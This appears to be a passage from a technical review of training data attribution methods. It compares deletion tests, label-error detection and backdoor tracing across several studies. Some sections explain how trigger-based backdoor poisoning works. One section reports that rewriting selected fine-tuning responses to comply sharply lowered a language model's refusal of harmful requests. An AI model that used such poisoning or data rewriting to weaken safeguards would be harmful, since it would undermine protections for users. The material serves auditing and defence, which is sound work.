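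An 88 percent match between the neighbours' labels and the network's predictions is no evidence that the neighbours mattered individually. Training pushes images of a class together in the last layer, so any of thousands of images could supply the right label.

### Separating the weights from the similarities

Tsai and colleagues ran a better-controlled test, with random removal as a baseline. They trained small three-layer convolutional networks on two-class subsets of two image datasets and two text datasets, with about 6,000 training examples per class. For each method, they removed the most negative examples in steps of 2 percent of the training set, up to 10 percent, and averaged the changes in the score. They repeated this for ten test inputs per network, using 50 networks for each image dataset and 200 for each text dataset. Each removal requires separate retraining, so testing five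 removal sizes on CIFAR-10 alone means retraining 2,500 networks per method.

The table gives the average deletion scores, where higher is better. "Tracked" weights come from the whole of training.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxicity (comments) | AGnews (news) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| RPS | 2.51 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Influence functions | 2.56 | 3.02 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
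| TracIn | 4.20 | 2.84 | 1.59 | 2.18 |
| Last-layer similarity, tracked weights | 3.44 | 2.26 | 1.34 | 2.14 |
| Tangent kernel, tracked weights | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |

RPS clearly beats random removal on both image datasets, so its negative terms identify examples that matter as a group. But on CIFAR-10 its score is only a little over half that of influence functions or TracIn. On Toxicity its 95 percent confidence interval, 0.37 ± 0.19, overlaps with the interval for random removal, 0.15 ± 0.19. Influence functions do no better there, but for the text datasets Tsai and colleagues computed them from the last layer alone. Both methods that use only the trained network's last layer therefore do badly on text.

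The tracked weights help to locate the fault in RPS. Instead of taking its weights from a refitted last layer, this variant adds up each example's loss derivative over every training step t that used the example:

$$\alpha_i = -\sum_{t:\, i \in B_t} \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\, L_i'(t)$$

Here B_t is the batch at step t and η_t is the step size. On CIFAR-10, using the new weights with the last-layer similarity raises the score from 1.65 to 2.26. Keeping the refit weights and replacing the similarity with the tangent kernel raises it to 2.27. Changing both raises it to 3.26, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined. The weights and the similarity therefore contribute about equally to the low score on CIFAR-10. On MNIST the weights are the main problem, since the tangent kernel with refit weights scores only 1.88, less than RPS itself.

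Tsai and colleagues think the tracked weights work better because the loss flattens out by the end of training, which makes the final derivatives less informative. That explains part of the difference, but the refit also doesn't use the labels directly, because it copies the network's outputs. Tsai and colleagues tried a third kind of weight, the loss derivative of the finished network measured against the true labels. With the tangent kernel, this scored 2.81 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.27 for refit weights and 3.26 for tracked ones. An auditor who has only the final network and the labels can therefore get about half of the improvement with very little computation and no record of training.

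These scores probably overstate how well all the methods work, because random removal doesn't control for class imbalance. In a two-class task, the examples that lower a test input's score most are likely to belong to the other class. Ten percent of 12,000 examples is 1,200, and if they all come from one class, that class loses a fifth of its examples. The network may then favour the test input's class because it sees more of it. Random removal takes about equally from both classes. A stricter control would remove random examples of the opposing class, and the gap between RPS and that control could be much smaller than the gap in the table. Comparisons between methods are safer, since most of them should gain from the imbalance in a similar way.

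### RPS on random subsets

*dattri* benchmarks RPS against influence functions, TracIn and TRAK. TRAK compares randomly compressed gradients and can average over several trained networks. To measure the true effect of removing a single example, the benchmark retrained each of two MNIST models 5,000 times, leaving out a different image each time. For the LDS, it used 50 networks trained on random halves of the training data.

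RPS predicted the effects of both the single removals and the random halves better than chance for logistic regression, but predicted neither better than chance for neural networks. The benchmark reports the best result over six values of the penalty strength λ, with and without scaled features, so a poor choice of λ is unlikely to explain the failure. Logistic regression has no layers before the last, so its features stay the same when an image is removed from the training set, as the RPS derivation assumes. A neural network learns its features from the training images, so removing one can change them.

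No method predicted single removals well for the neural network, which is unsurprising with only one noisy run per image. Influence functions also lost much of their accuracy on random halves. In the larger tests, on a ResNet-9, a music generator and a small language model, only TRAK had a clearly positive LDS, and only when averaged over several networks. RPS's advantage is speed. It took about one second on the small MNIST network, while TRAK with 50 networks took 68 seconds.

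The method can have a good deletion score on images and a poor LDS because the two tests remove different examples. Case deletion removes hundreds of examples from the extreme end of the list, all with estimated effects in the same direction. LDS removes a random half of the training set, which includes both positive and negative examples, so the method has to weigh them correctly across the whole set.

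### Attribution from networks that have learned nothing

Some attribution methods give informative scores even on an untrained network. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, applied TRAK, influence functions, TracIn and RPS to networks with random parameters, then tested the scores against networks trained on random subsets. The first three did better than chance, with TRAK the best, while RPS was close to random. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, TRAK scores from the pretrained model, before any training on that text, had an LDS of 0.182, slightly higher than the 0.161 from the fine-tuned model.

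Zhang and colleagues suggest that gradients in an untrained network already point in directions that reduce the loss, so they can be used to identify which training examples would help with which test inputs. This is useful for selecting data with little compute, but it is a problem for auditors, because a list can predict retraining better than chance without reflecting anything the audited network has learned. A positive LDS therefore can't show that the list describes that network in particular.

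RPS's failure on untrained networks is little evidence that it reads learned features, which those networks lack, because *dattri* found it about as poor on trained networks.

Zhang and colleagues also trained substitute networks to imitate a ResNet-9's outputs and computed TRAK scores from the substitutes. The substitutes' outputs moved closer to the original's, but the LDS hardly changed. It rose from 0.099 to 0.105 for a larger ResNet-18 and fell from 0.137 to 0.118 for a plain convolutional network. A tiny network of the same general design as the target, with 1.5 percent of its parameters, reached 0.212 without any imitation. As in the earlier toy models, a surrogate can match a network's outputs without accurately predicting the effect of removing examples, so an auditor can't improve those predictions just by making the surrogate match the network more closely.

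Zhang and colleagues point out a related limit of the LDS. Its ground truth comes entirely from newly trained networks, so it measures how data affects a training procedure on average. An auditor explaining one error by one deployed network may be asking about something peculiar to that training run. Retraining from fresh seeds cannot answer that question, because the peculiarity is lost with the original parameters.

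### Deleting and rewriting in larger models

Two experiments from 2026 removed examples in bulk and got different results. In one, Bouadi and colleagues removed the 5 percent of artificial tasks that influence functions ranked highest, which lowered a tabular model's ranking score by 0.013. Removing the lowest-ranked 5 percent instead raised the score by 0.003. Both changes were in the predicted direction, although the standard deviation between random removals was 0.004. Removing the top 10 percent lowered the score by 0.012, no more than removing the top 5 percent had. Every retrained model got the same number of updates, so it saw the remaining tasks more often, which may have made up for part of the loss.

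In that comparison, TRAK beat random removal by only 0.001, compared with 0.008 for influence functions, even though TRAK had been the best method in the *dattri* benchmark. A method's results on one kind of test therefore don't reliably predict its results on another.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models with one to seven billion parameters. They used influence functions to rank the training examples by their estimated effect on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the 2.5 percent of examples at either end of the ranking, or counting them twice, had weak effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Keeping the same examples' instructions but rewriting each response to either decline or answer moved the models strongly in the intended direction, and more than the same rewriting did on random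 examples.

They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in a seven-billion-parameter model. The table gives the results on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests on which a higher score means safer behaviour. The unmodified model scored 0.841.

| Examples chosen | Deleted | Rewritten to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to strengthen refusal | 0.825 | 0.416 |
| Predicted to weaken refusal | 0.825 | 0.584 |
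| Random | 0.806 | 0.631 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly taught the model to refuse did less harm than deleting random ones. Rewriting them halved the score, but rewriting random examples also had a large effect, and on another benchmark it did slightly more damage than rewriting the selected ones.

Luo and colleagues conclude that influential examples have leverage that deletion doesn't reveal. This is a fair conclusion about where to intervene, but it doesn't show that the ranking explains why the model refuses. Rewriting a response adds new content to the training data, so the effect depends on that content, and the original response may have contributed little. An auditor who claims that these examples caused the refusals is making a claim about the original responses, and the deletion results are evidence against that claim.

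### Redundant examples and group effects

Redundancy could explain why deletion so often does less than expected, and it also limits what an auditor can conclude from a successful deletion. This is clearer if the earlier model has fifty identical examples instead of two. With n copies and the same penalty of 0.01w², the output for a test input of 1 is n/(n + 0.01). Removing all fifty copies lowers the output from 0.9998 to zero, while removing only one lowers it by about 0.000004. An auditor who divided the group's effect equally would credit each copy with 0.02, about 5,000 times the effect of removing that copy alone.

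Testing on random halves would miss these copies too. A random half contains about 25 of them, which still gives an output of 0.9996. The chance that it leaves out all fifty is less than one in a trillion. With ten copies, about one random half in a thousand would leave them all out. An attribution method could therefore get a good LDS and still miss a planted group entirely.

When deleting a group of examples changes the output, the change can be attributed only to the group as a whole. In the experiments of Tsai and colleagues, even the smallest group had around 240 examples. A few of them may have caused the whole change, or removing each one may have mattered only because the others were removed too. The result is evidence that these examples together held the score down, but it provides almost no evidence about the top-ranked example on its own. Bouadi and colleagues acknowledge the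 same limit for their tasks.

An auditor can do better with the four mislabeled antelope photographs because the group is so small. She could retrain many times without all four, and as many times with nothing removed, and compare how often each set of networks misclassifies the twelve test antelopes. She should also retrain without four random antelope photographs as a control. If the errors disappeared only when the four suspect photographs were removed, she could test the 14 smaller combinations of them to find out whether one photograph was enough to cause the errors. With fifty suspect photographs, there would be more than a quadrillion combinations, so she would have to settle for a conclusion about the group as a whole.

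## Finding planted label errors and planted poison

Retraining is too noisy to check the effect of most single examples. A test that takes less compute is to plant faults in a dataset, train a network on it and count how many of the planted examples an attribution method ranks near the top. Experimenters usually plant wrong labels or backdoors, and a method that finds one kind of fault can miss the other.

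### The flipped-label test

To test how well a method finds label errors, the experimenter changes the labels of some training examples, trains a model on the result and ranks the examples from most to least suspect. A simulated inspector works down the ranking and corrects every wrong label. The main score is the share of the changed labels that the inspector finds after checking a given share of the data. Checking a random tenth of the data finds about a tenth of the changed labels. The best possible score depends on how many labels were changed. If 10 percent were changed, a perfect ranking puts them all in the first tenth, but if 25 percent were changed, the first tenth can hold only 40 percent of them.

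Yeh and colleagues flipped 40 percent of the labels on CIFAR-10 photographs of automobiles and horses, which left the model with a test accuracy of 0.55. They ranked the images by the size of the representer weight for the given label, corrected the flips found so far, retrained the model and measured its accuracy. Averaged over five random splits, RPS found as many flips as influence functions did and gave higher test accuracy, and both beat random checking. Yeh and colleagues refer to four ranking methods but describe only these three. The model was logistic regression, a linear classifier, so the result is weak evidence about networks that learn their own features.

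Sui and colleagues ran the test on deeper models, with 20 to 30 percent of the labels flipped at random. They used a ResNet for photographs of horses and cars, a recurrent network for film reviews, and an ensemble of decision trees for credit records. On the photographs, RPS-LJE, their alternative to RPS, found 3 percent more of the flips than RPS after 40 percent of the data was checked, a difference of about 60 images. On the reviews, it found about 1 percent more, or 35 reviews. They left RPS out of the credit test because it needs a refit that tree ensembles don't allow.

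These gains are small compared with the share of flips that each method missed. A perfect ranking would have found every flip by that point, but every plotted method had found less than 70 percent of them, on both the photographs and the reviews. One likely reason is that a deep network can memorise wrong labels, which then no longer look suspicious.

### What the rankings have in common

The methods in these tests are more alike than you would expect from their names. In a two-class model with a single logit, the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the last layer is, up to sign, r times the feature vector f, where r is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the example's label. The table gives the size of each suspicion score for an example, computed from last-layer gradients only.

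| Score | Size |
|---|---|
| Training loss | −log(1 − r) |
| Representer weight | r / (2λn) |
| RPS term of the example on itself | r‖f‖² / (2λn) |
| RPS-LJE term on itself, without the equal share | r fᵀH⁻¹f / n |
| Self-influence | r² fᵀH⁻¹f |
| TracIn score on itself | the sum of ηr²‖f‖² over checkpoints |

Every score grows with r. The representer weight depends only on r, so ranking by it gives the same order as ranking by training loss.

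The loss has to come from the same model as the weights, because label-trained RPS adds a penalty to the last layer. This changes the probabilities, so the original network's losses could give a slightly different order.

The other scores multiply r, or its square, by a factor that depends on the features. The factor fᵀH⁻¹f is large for examples with unusual features, and ‖f‖² for those with long feature vectors. These factors can change the ranking, but Sui and colleagues note that ranking by the RPS weight or by the example's term on itself made no difference. The similar results for RPS and influence functions are therefore weak support for either method, since both mostly detect the same residual.

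A successful test shows that the model fits flipped examples badly, but not that its predictions rely on them, because the ranking doesn't use any test predictions. Yeh and colleagues also report higher accuracy after correcting labels, which is better evidence of an effect. An example adds its weight times its features to the last layer, so correcting the flips with the largest weights may well change the model most. But ranking the images by that model's training loss would have led to the same corrections in the same order, and so to the same improvement.

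### Adding training loss to the comparison

Neither of these studies describes a ranking by training loss, but Mercier, Siddiqui and colleagues (2020) included one in *Interpreting Deep Models through the Lens of Data*. They flipped 10, 25 or 50 percent of the labels in three collections of time series, trained convolutional networks on them, and compared ranking by loss with RPS and six rankings based on influence functions. The largest collection is synthetic, and its task is to detect whether a series contains an anomaly.

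The table shows the results for this collection with 10 percent of the labels flipped and 10 percent of the data inspected. Mercier and colleagues list 45,000 training series, but the ranks they report end at 35,000, and their percentages fit 3,500 flips rather than 4,500. The counts below therefore assume 3,500 flips and 3,500 inspections.

| Ranking | Flips found | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 94.11% | 3,294 |
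| Best influence ranking | 84.37% | 2,953 |
| Representer values, lowest first | 11.74% | 411 |
| Representer values, highest first | 10.40% | 364 |
| Random | 9.40% | 329 |

If an inspector checked the 3,500 series ranked highest by loss, only 206 would have correct labels. The better of the two representer rankings would give her 411 flips, so she would have to check more than eight series for each flip she found. Chance would give about 350, so the improvement is probably real, but it is too small to be useful. The influence result slightly overstates the method's performance, because 84.37 percent comes from the best of six rankings, and the worst found 12.48 percent. An auditor who didn't know where the errors were would have to choose a ranking before knowing which one works.

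Ranking by loss also found the most flips in the other two collections when 10 percent of the labels were wrong. On FordB, a two-class collection that the network learned poorly, it found 70.86 percent of the flips in the first tenth of examples checked. The best influence ranking found 45.66 percent, and neither representer ranking beat random checking. On Character Trajectories, which has 20 classes and 138 flips, loss found 121, the best influence ranking 112 and random checking 12. The highest representer values found 53 and the lowest found 3, but that advantage disappeared when 25 percent of the labels were wrong.

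Ranking by loss takes almost no extra compute, since training already computes the loss. Mercier and colleagues also combined the rankings. On the anomaly data, adding one of the influence rankings to loss found five more flips, while adding both representer rankings left the rounded score unchanged. In a sample of 100 series with 13 flips, loss found 11 and representer values found 2, including one that every other method missed. A random tenth of the series should contain one or two of the flips, so that one extra find doesn't justify running RPS as well.

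The same experiment shows that how easy a wrong label is to find has little to do with how much it influences predictions. The network reached 98.48 percent accuracy when trained with 10 percent of its labels flipped, and 98.33 percent with 25 percent flipped. Thousands of extra wrong labels had almost no effect on its accuracy, yet nearly every series in the first tenth of the loss ranking had a flipped label. The network had mostly failed to fit these labels, which is why their losses were high. Mercier and colleagues also deleted the suspect series without inspecting them and found that this worked no better than keeping them, but with accuracy already at 98 percent there was little to gain.

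### Why the representer values failed

Ranking in the wrong direction can't explain the failure on the anomaly data. The lowest and highest tenths of the ranking together contain 22 percent of the flips, close to the 20 percent expected in two random tenths.

Label-trained weights should have behaved differently, whichever class's weight Mercier and colleagues used. If they used the weight for each example's given label, most flips would be at the high end, because that weight is never negative and is largest for badly fitted examples. If they used the weight for "anomaly" for every series, those wrongly labelled as anomalies would be at the high end and anomalies wrongly labelled as normal would be at the low end. In both cases the two tails together should hold most of the flips, provided that the refitted model disagreed with the wrong labels as often as the original network did.

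A plausible explanation is that they fitted RPS to the network's outputs instead of to the labels. They describe an extra training step based on the pre-softmax activations, which is consistent with this version. In this version, an example's weight doesn't reflect a wrong label if the network predicts the correct one. Suppose an anomaly is wrongly labelled "normal", and the network gives "anomaly" a probability of 0.98 while the refitted model gives it 0.95. Its weight is the same as that of a correctly labelled anomaly with the same features, but the network's loss is about 3.9 for the wrong label and 0.02 for the correct one.

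This explanation is an inference, and it has gaps. An auditor could take the labels into account by reading the weight for each example's given label. In the example above, that weight is positive for the correct label and negative for the wrong one, so ranking from the lowest value would find the flip. The explanation therefore holds only if Mercier and colleagues used the weight for a fixed class or for the predicted class, and they don't specify which weight they used. It also doesn't account for the 53 flips on Character Trajectories, unless that network had memorised some of the wrong labels and its outputs revealed them.

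Sui and colleagues' results are a further difficulty. They describe the output-fitted version of RPS, and RPS clearly beat random checking on their data. If they used that version for the flipped-label test too, fitting to outputs doesn't always ruin the ranking. Their ResNet may have memorised more of the flipped labels. A penalised refit would then match the network's confident outputs poorly on odd examples, and would give those examples large weights. A direct test would compare both versions of RPS and the training loss on the same network.

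An auditor doesn't need to settle this before checking labels, because she can simply use the training loss.

### Random flips and systematic errors

All three studies planted their own label flips, and none counted how many natural labelling errors a ranking finds. Natural errors tend to follow a pattern, because people confuse similar things or consistently apply a wrong rule. A network can learn such a pattern, which makes the errors harder to find.

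Suppose a tenth of all antelope photographs carry a random wrong label. A network that learns the overall pattern gives "antelope" a probability of about 0.9, so the correct labels have a loss of about 0.11 and the wrong ones a loss of at least 2.3. Now suppose that annotators label 80 percent of the photographs of a small antelope beside a zebra as "zebra". The network can recognise this kind of scene and give "zebra" a probability of 0.8. The wrong labels then have a loss of 0.22 and the correct "antelope" labels a loss of 1.61, so an inspector who starts with the highest losses would check the correct labels first.

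The time-series experiments contain an extreme case of this reversal. With half the labels flipped in the two-class anomaly data, the labels no longer indicate which class is which. The network happened to learn the reverse of the true rule and scored 16.97 percent on the test set. The flipped labels mostly matched its predictions, so the first tenth of the loss ranking contained only 3.35 percent of the flips, about a third of what random checking would find.

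Checking half the data in the order given by one influence ranking found 83.06 percent of those flips, while checking half in order of loss found 16.93 percent. Mercier and colleagues read this as a sign that influence functions don't depend strongly on the network having learned the right concept. But the two figures add up to almost exactly 100, as they would if most of the flips were in the first half of one ranking and the second half of the other. An auditor couldn't know which end of a ranking to start from unless she already knew that the network had learned the wrong rule.

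Flipping half the labels did far less damage on Character Trajectories. The network still reached 88.39 percent accuracy, and all 138 series in the first tenth of the loss ranking had flipped labels. The dataset has 20 classes, so the wrong labels were presumably spread over many alternatives, and the true label was still the most common one for each kind of series. How well loss ranking works depends less on the number of wrong labels than on whether the network can still learn the right ones.

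The four mislabeled antelope photographs are closer to what auditors meet in practice, because their errors follow a rule. Yeh and colleagues found them without using the label ranking. They report that the network classified one as a deer, which was neither its label nor the animal they had seen in it. That photograph must have had a fairly high loss, so a loss ranking might have found it. Whether it would have found the other three depends on how well the network had learned to ignore small antelopes.

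Ranking by loss also flags correctly labeled examples that are rare or difficult, so automatically deleting everything near the top of the list could do real harm.

### Tracing a backdoor

A backdoor is a systematic labelling error designed by an attacker. The attacker adds a small mark, called a trigger, to some training examples and gives them all the same target label. The network learns to predict that label whenever the trigger is present. The poisoned examples then have low losses, so a label checker is unlikely to flag them.

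Backdoors have one advantage over random label flips as a test of attribution. A network trained without the trigger is unlikely to associate it with the target class, so if the attack works, the experimenter can be fairly confident that the poisoned images as a group cause it, without measuring the effect of removing each one.

Engel and colleagues placed a yellow square in a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, changed those images' labels to the target class and trained a convolutional network. For each test image, with and without the square, they found the five most similar training images under each kernel. They flagged the test image as poisoned if at least three of those five had the square. Precision is the share of flagged images that had the square, and recall is the share of images with the square that they flagged.

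The test uses only similarities, not the weights. The table also gives the rank correlation between the network and the full surrogate, which does use the weights, on clean test images and on images with the square.

| Kernel | Rank correlation, clean | Rank correlation, with square | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace tangent kernel | 0.643 | 0.569 | 99.99% | 100.00% |
| Trace tangent kernel, without cosine scaling | 0.344 | 0.125 | 99.99% | 99.97% |
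| Trace tangent kernel, projected | 0.565 | 0.418 | 99.99% | 99.97% |
| Gradient of the summed logits, projected | 0.554 | 0.665 | 99.99% | 100.00% |
| Features from many layers | 0.430 | 0.261 | 99.71% | 100.00% |
| Last-layer features | 0.552 | 0.454 | 50.61% | 1.65% |

The last row reverses the figures that Engel and colleagues print, a precision of 1.65 percent and a recall of 50.61 percent, because those can't both be right. Each test set has 10,000 images, so a recall of 50.61 percent means 5,061 correct flags, and precision would be 34 percent even if every clean image were flagged too. The swapped figures fit exactly, and they mean that the kernel flagged 165 images with the square and 161 without it. Five training images picked at random would raise the flag about 0.9 percent of the time, so last-layer similarity did little better than chance and didn't distinguish the two sets.

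The other five kernels found nearly all the images with the square, whether or not their surrogates matched the network well. An auditor who chose a kernel for its rank correlation could have picked the only one that failed. Features from many layers agree less with the network than last-layer features do, both on clean images (0.430 against 0.552) and on images with the square, but they wrongly flagged only about 29 clean images. Without cosine scaling, the trace kernel's rank correlation on images with the square was 0.125, but it still found 99.97 percent of them.

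She could have seen the problem by checking accuracy on triggered images. The last-layer surrogate was 81 points less accurate than the network on images with the square, so it wasn't reproducing the attack at all. The surrogate built on features from many layers was 14 points less accurate, and the others were within about a point of the network.

That 81-point gap is also a reason not to blame last-layer features in general. The network's logits are a linear function of these features, and scaling a feature vector to length one changes the winning class only through the bias terms. A good linear surrogate should therefore reproduce most of the network's answers, including its response to the square. Both the similarities and the fitted surrogate failed, so Engel and colleagues may have extracted the features incorrectly. Or the square's effect on the features may be too small, relative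 to everything else in them, for either nearest neighbours or the fit to detect.

The near-perfect scores came from an experiment in which the poison made up a tenth of the training set and always had the same conspicuous mark, so each test image with the square had about 5,000 poisoned training images that might resemble it. The experiment included no comparison with a kernel based on raw pixels or an untrained network, which might also have matched yellow squares. The flagging rule requires knowing which training images are poisoned, which is what an auditor is trying to find out. In practice, she would start from an input known to trigger the attack and look for an unusual feature shared by its nearest training images.

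### Averaging over several trained models

In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard (2021) used poisoning attacks to test complete attribution scores, including the weights. They trained small convolutional networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST and the letter A from B in CoMNIST. In MNIST, they poisoned 100 of the 1,000 training images by adding a trigger to zeros and relabelling them as ones. They did the same in CoMNIST, relabelling As as Bs. They then checked whether poisoned training images had higher average scores than clean ones for test images with the trigger.

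Before running the attacks, they measured how much each method's scores change between training runs, including RPS, which the stability studies discussed earlier had left out. When only the random starting parameters differed, the RPS rankings from two networks had a rank correlation of 0.906 on MNIST and 0.897 on CoMNIST. The correlations for influence functions were 0.014 and 0.004, and those for actual leave-one-out retraining were also near zero, at 0.037 and 0.004.

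K and Søgaard conclude that leave-one-out effects are a poor standard for judging attribution methods. They argue that an example's influence depends on the state of the model and on the rest of the data, so one run isn't enough to measure it. They propose training several networks with different starting parameters and data orders, then averaging the attribution scores across them.

A standard formula from statistics shows what averaging can achieve. If scores from two single runs have a correlation of ρ, and the differences between runs are independent noise, two separate averages over m runs have a correlation of

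$$\rho_m = \frac{m\rho}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For RPS on CoMNIST, the Pearson correlation between single runs was 0.50. The formula predicts 0.95 for averages over 20 runs, and K and Søgaard measured 0.943. For influence functions on MNIST, the correlation between single runs was only 0.008. The formula predicts that averaging 20 runs would raise it to 0.14 and that reaching 0.5 would take about 124 runs, but the measured value after 20 runs was 0.005.

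The table shows how much two lists overlap in their top tenth. By chance, they would overlap by 10 percent. It compares lists from single networks with lists averaged over 20 networks. The last column shows whether the averaged scores found the poison in CoMNIST. Grad-Dot is the inner product of the training and test examples' loss gradients in the finished network, and Grad-Cos is the cosine between them.

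| Method | MNIST, single | MNIST, averaged | CoMNIST, single | CoMNIST, averaged | Found CoMNIST poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPS | 67.5% | 93.5% | 62.2% | 82.5% | No |
| Influence functions | 28.9% | 28.9% | 25.3% | 26.7% | No |
| TracIn, every step | 21.9% | 18.6% | 23.2% | 38.4% | Yes |
| TracInCP | 62.4% | 81.7% | 61.2% | 83.0% | Yes |
| Grad-Dot | 57.8% | 87.3% | 64.5% | 77.9% | No |
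| Grad-Cos | 62.2% | 89.4% | 35.2% | 62.1% | Yes |

Averaged scores from every method identified the poison on MNIST, but on CoMNIST only those from Grad-Cos and the two versions of TracIn did. RPS failed on CoMNIST even though its list was among the most repeatable, while step-by-step TracIn succeeded with a top tenth that changed a great deal between sets of networks. Averaging removes the noise in a score, but it doesn't correct a score that measures the wrong thing.

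The residual r may explain which methods failed on CoMNIST. RPS, Grad-Dot and influence functions all multiply by the training example's residual in the finished network, and a network that has learned the trigger leaves very small residuals on poisoned images. A poisoned image therefore ranks above a difficult clean one only if it is far more similar to the test image. Grad-Cos divides out the size of the residual. TracIn includes earlier stages of training, when the network had not yet learned the trigger and the residuals were large.

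The kernels that Engel and colleagues used to find the yellow squares contain no residual, so their success fits the same pattern. The earlier result of Bouadi and colleagues also fits it, in which TracIn was better than influence functions at picking out artificial training tasks with a planted cue. But K and Søgaard didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't account for the success of all the methods on MNIST. An auditor could test it by removing the residual from RPS and ranking the training images by last-layer similarity alone.

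These networks were tiny and trained on about a thousand images, so 20 runs took little compute. For a large model, even a second run may be impractical. When multiple runs are feasible, averaging across them suits an auditor who is looking for poison, because the same poisoned images should create the backdoor in most networks trained on them.

Neither study deleted the images it found and retrained to see whether the backdoor disappeared. This should be one of the easier retraining tests. A working backdoor changes the prediction on most triggered inputs, so a few retraining runs would be enough to distinguish its disappearance from ordinary variation between runs. If the backdoor survived, the auditor would know the list had missed some of the poison.

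## Networks that store their examples, compared with after-the-fact readings

An auditor who deletes suspected poison from an ordinary network's training set has to retrain the network to see the effect. If a model stores its examples and predicts from them, she can delete the suspects and run the model again. The simplest such model is a nearest-neighbour classifier. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (Chen and Shah, 2018) attributes the method's lasting popularity partly to interpretability, since the retrieved examples are the evidence for each prediction. But someone still has to choose the features and the distance, and Chen and Shah warn that a poor choice can make prediction impossible. Recent versions take their features from large pretrained networks.

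### One prediction from a stored set

Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024), in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, built a classifier of this kind for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Its encoder is a pretrained network that turns an image into a feature vector, and the encoder's parameters stay frozen. Its memory is a database that holds the feature vector and label of every training image. For a new photograph, the classifier computes the features, retrieves the k stored vectors closest to them by cosine distance, and adds up the neighbours' weights for each label c:

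$$s_c(x) = \sum_{i \in N_k(x)} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[y_i = c], \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{2 + \text{rank}_i}$$

Here N_k(x) is the set of the k nearest stored images, and the bracket equals 1 if image i has label c and 0 otherwise. The classifier outputs the label with the highest total. If the nearest image has rank 0, the first five weights are 0.500, 0.333, 0.250, 0.200 and 0.167.

Suppose the classifier uses five neighbours and the new photograph shows an antelope. The nearest stored image, A, also shows an antelope, but its label is "zebra". The table gives the votes before and after an auditor deletes A.

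| Stored image | Label | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | zebra (wrong) | 0.500 | deleted |
| B | antelope | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| C | zebra | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| D | antelope | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| E | antelope | 0.167 | 0.200 |
| F | deer | not retrieved | 0.167 |

Before the deletion, "zebra" wins by 0.750 to 0.700. Afterwards "antelope" has 0.950, "zebra" 0.333 and "deer" 0.167, so the answer changes.

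The total for "zebra" falls by 0.417, although A's vote was worth 0.500, because C moves up a place and gains 0.083. So even in this classifier, an example's term doesn't always equal its removal effect. The auditor can still get the exact effect by recounting the votes, without a training run or noise from random seeds. Deleting a stored image that isn't among the five nearest has no effect on this answer.

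The auditor can test groups of examples in the same way. Deleting one planted copy of an image would still have little effect while the others remained, but she could delete them all and get the new answer almost at once.

Accuracy is a fair test of the neighbour weights because they help produce the network's outputs, whereas representer weights are not determined by the outputs. Geirhos and colleagues found that accuracy fell as more neighbours voted when votes were equal or weighted by distance. When votes were weighted by rank, accuracy rose and then levelled off.

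### The cost in accuracy, and what editing can do

With DINOv2 as the encoder and 1.28 million ImageNet training images in memory, the classifier with rank weights was right on 83.6 percent of test images, compared with 86.3 percent for a linear classifier on the same features. The gap was much wider on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, where the memory classifier scored 58.8 percent and the linear classifier 71.3 percent. On sketches, the memory classifier was slightly better, at 61.5 percent against 59.3 percent.

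In return, the memory is easy to edit. Geirhos and colleagues added images from 64 new classes without any training, and the classifier recognised about 87 percent of new test images from those classes, while its ImageNet accuracy barely changed. Deleting the added images restores the original classifier exactly.

They also used the memory to look for harmful examples by classifying every training image with the help of the others and counting how often each stored image contributed to a wrong answer. Deleting the worst images raised accuracy from 83.6 to 83.7 percent, while reducing their weight raised it to 84.1 percent. The gains are small, but the procedure needs only one pass through the encoder per training image. The equivalent leave-one-out test on an ordinary network would take 1.28 million training runs.

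A more elaborate system can recover the lost accuracy, but it no longer uses a simple vote. When Geirhos and colleagues gave the 50 nearest images and their labels to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model, it scored 88.5 percent, compared with 69.6 percent without the neighbours. The stored examples clearly matter here, but Gemini does not assign each one an explicit weight when it combines them. An auditor can still delete a neighbour and run the model again.

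Stored labels sometimes come from another network rather than from people, as in a version of the memory scaled up towards a billion images. An auditor could trace a mistake to one stored image and its wrong label, but would have to examine the other network's training to explain that label.

### Votes weighted by how reliable a label looks

*An Embedding is Worth a Thousand Noisy Labels* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues, 2024) introduces WANN, a nearest-neighbour classifier for datasets with many wrong labels. WANN first gives each stored example a reliability score, η. It sets the example aside and finds the smallest odd number of neighbours, k′, from 11 to 51, whose majority vote matches the example's label. The score is 1/k′, or 1/51 if no number in that range works. An antelope labeled "zebra" that lies among correctly labeled antelopes would get 1/51.

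To classify a new image, WANN finds the nearest stored example and its η, a score for how reliable the example's label is. It then takes a vote among the 1/η nearest neighbours, so more neighbours vote when the nearest label is less reliable. Each vote is weighted by that neighbour's own η, and the least reliable label has about a fifth of the weight of the most reliable one.

The table compares WANN with linear classifiers on the same DINOv2 features. The wrong labels are real annotators' mistakes. The last column gives the best of 13 alternative training methods, most designed for noisy labels.

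| Training labels | WANN | Linear, ordinary loss | Linear, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 99.36% | 99.40% | 99.44% |
| CIFAR-10, 9% wrong | 99.32% | 98.46% | 99.25% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | 97.21% | 93.20% | 98.28% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 91.68% | 93.38% | 93.47% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% wrong | 85.44% | 83.10% | 86.25% |

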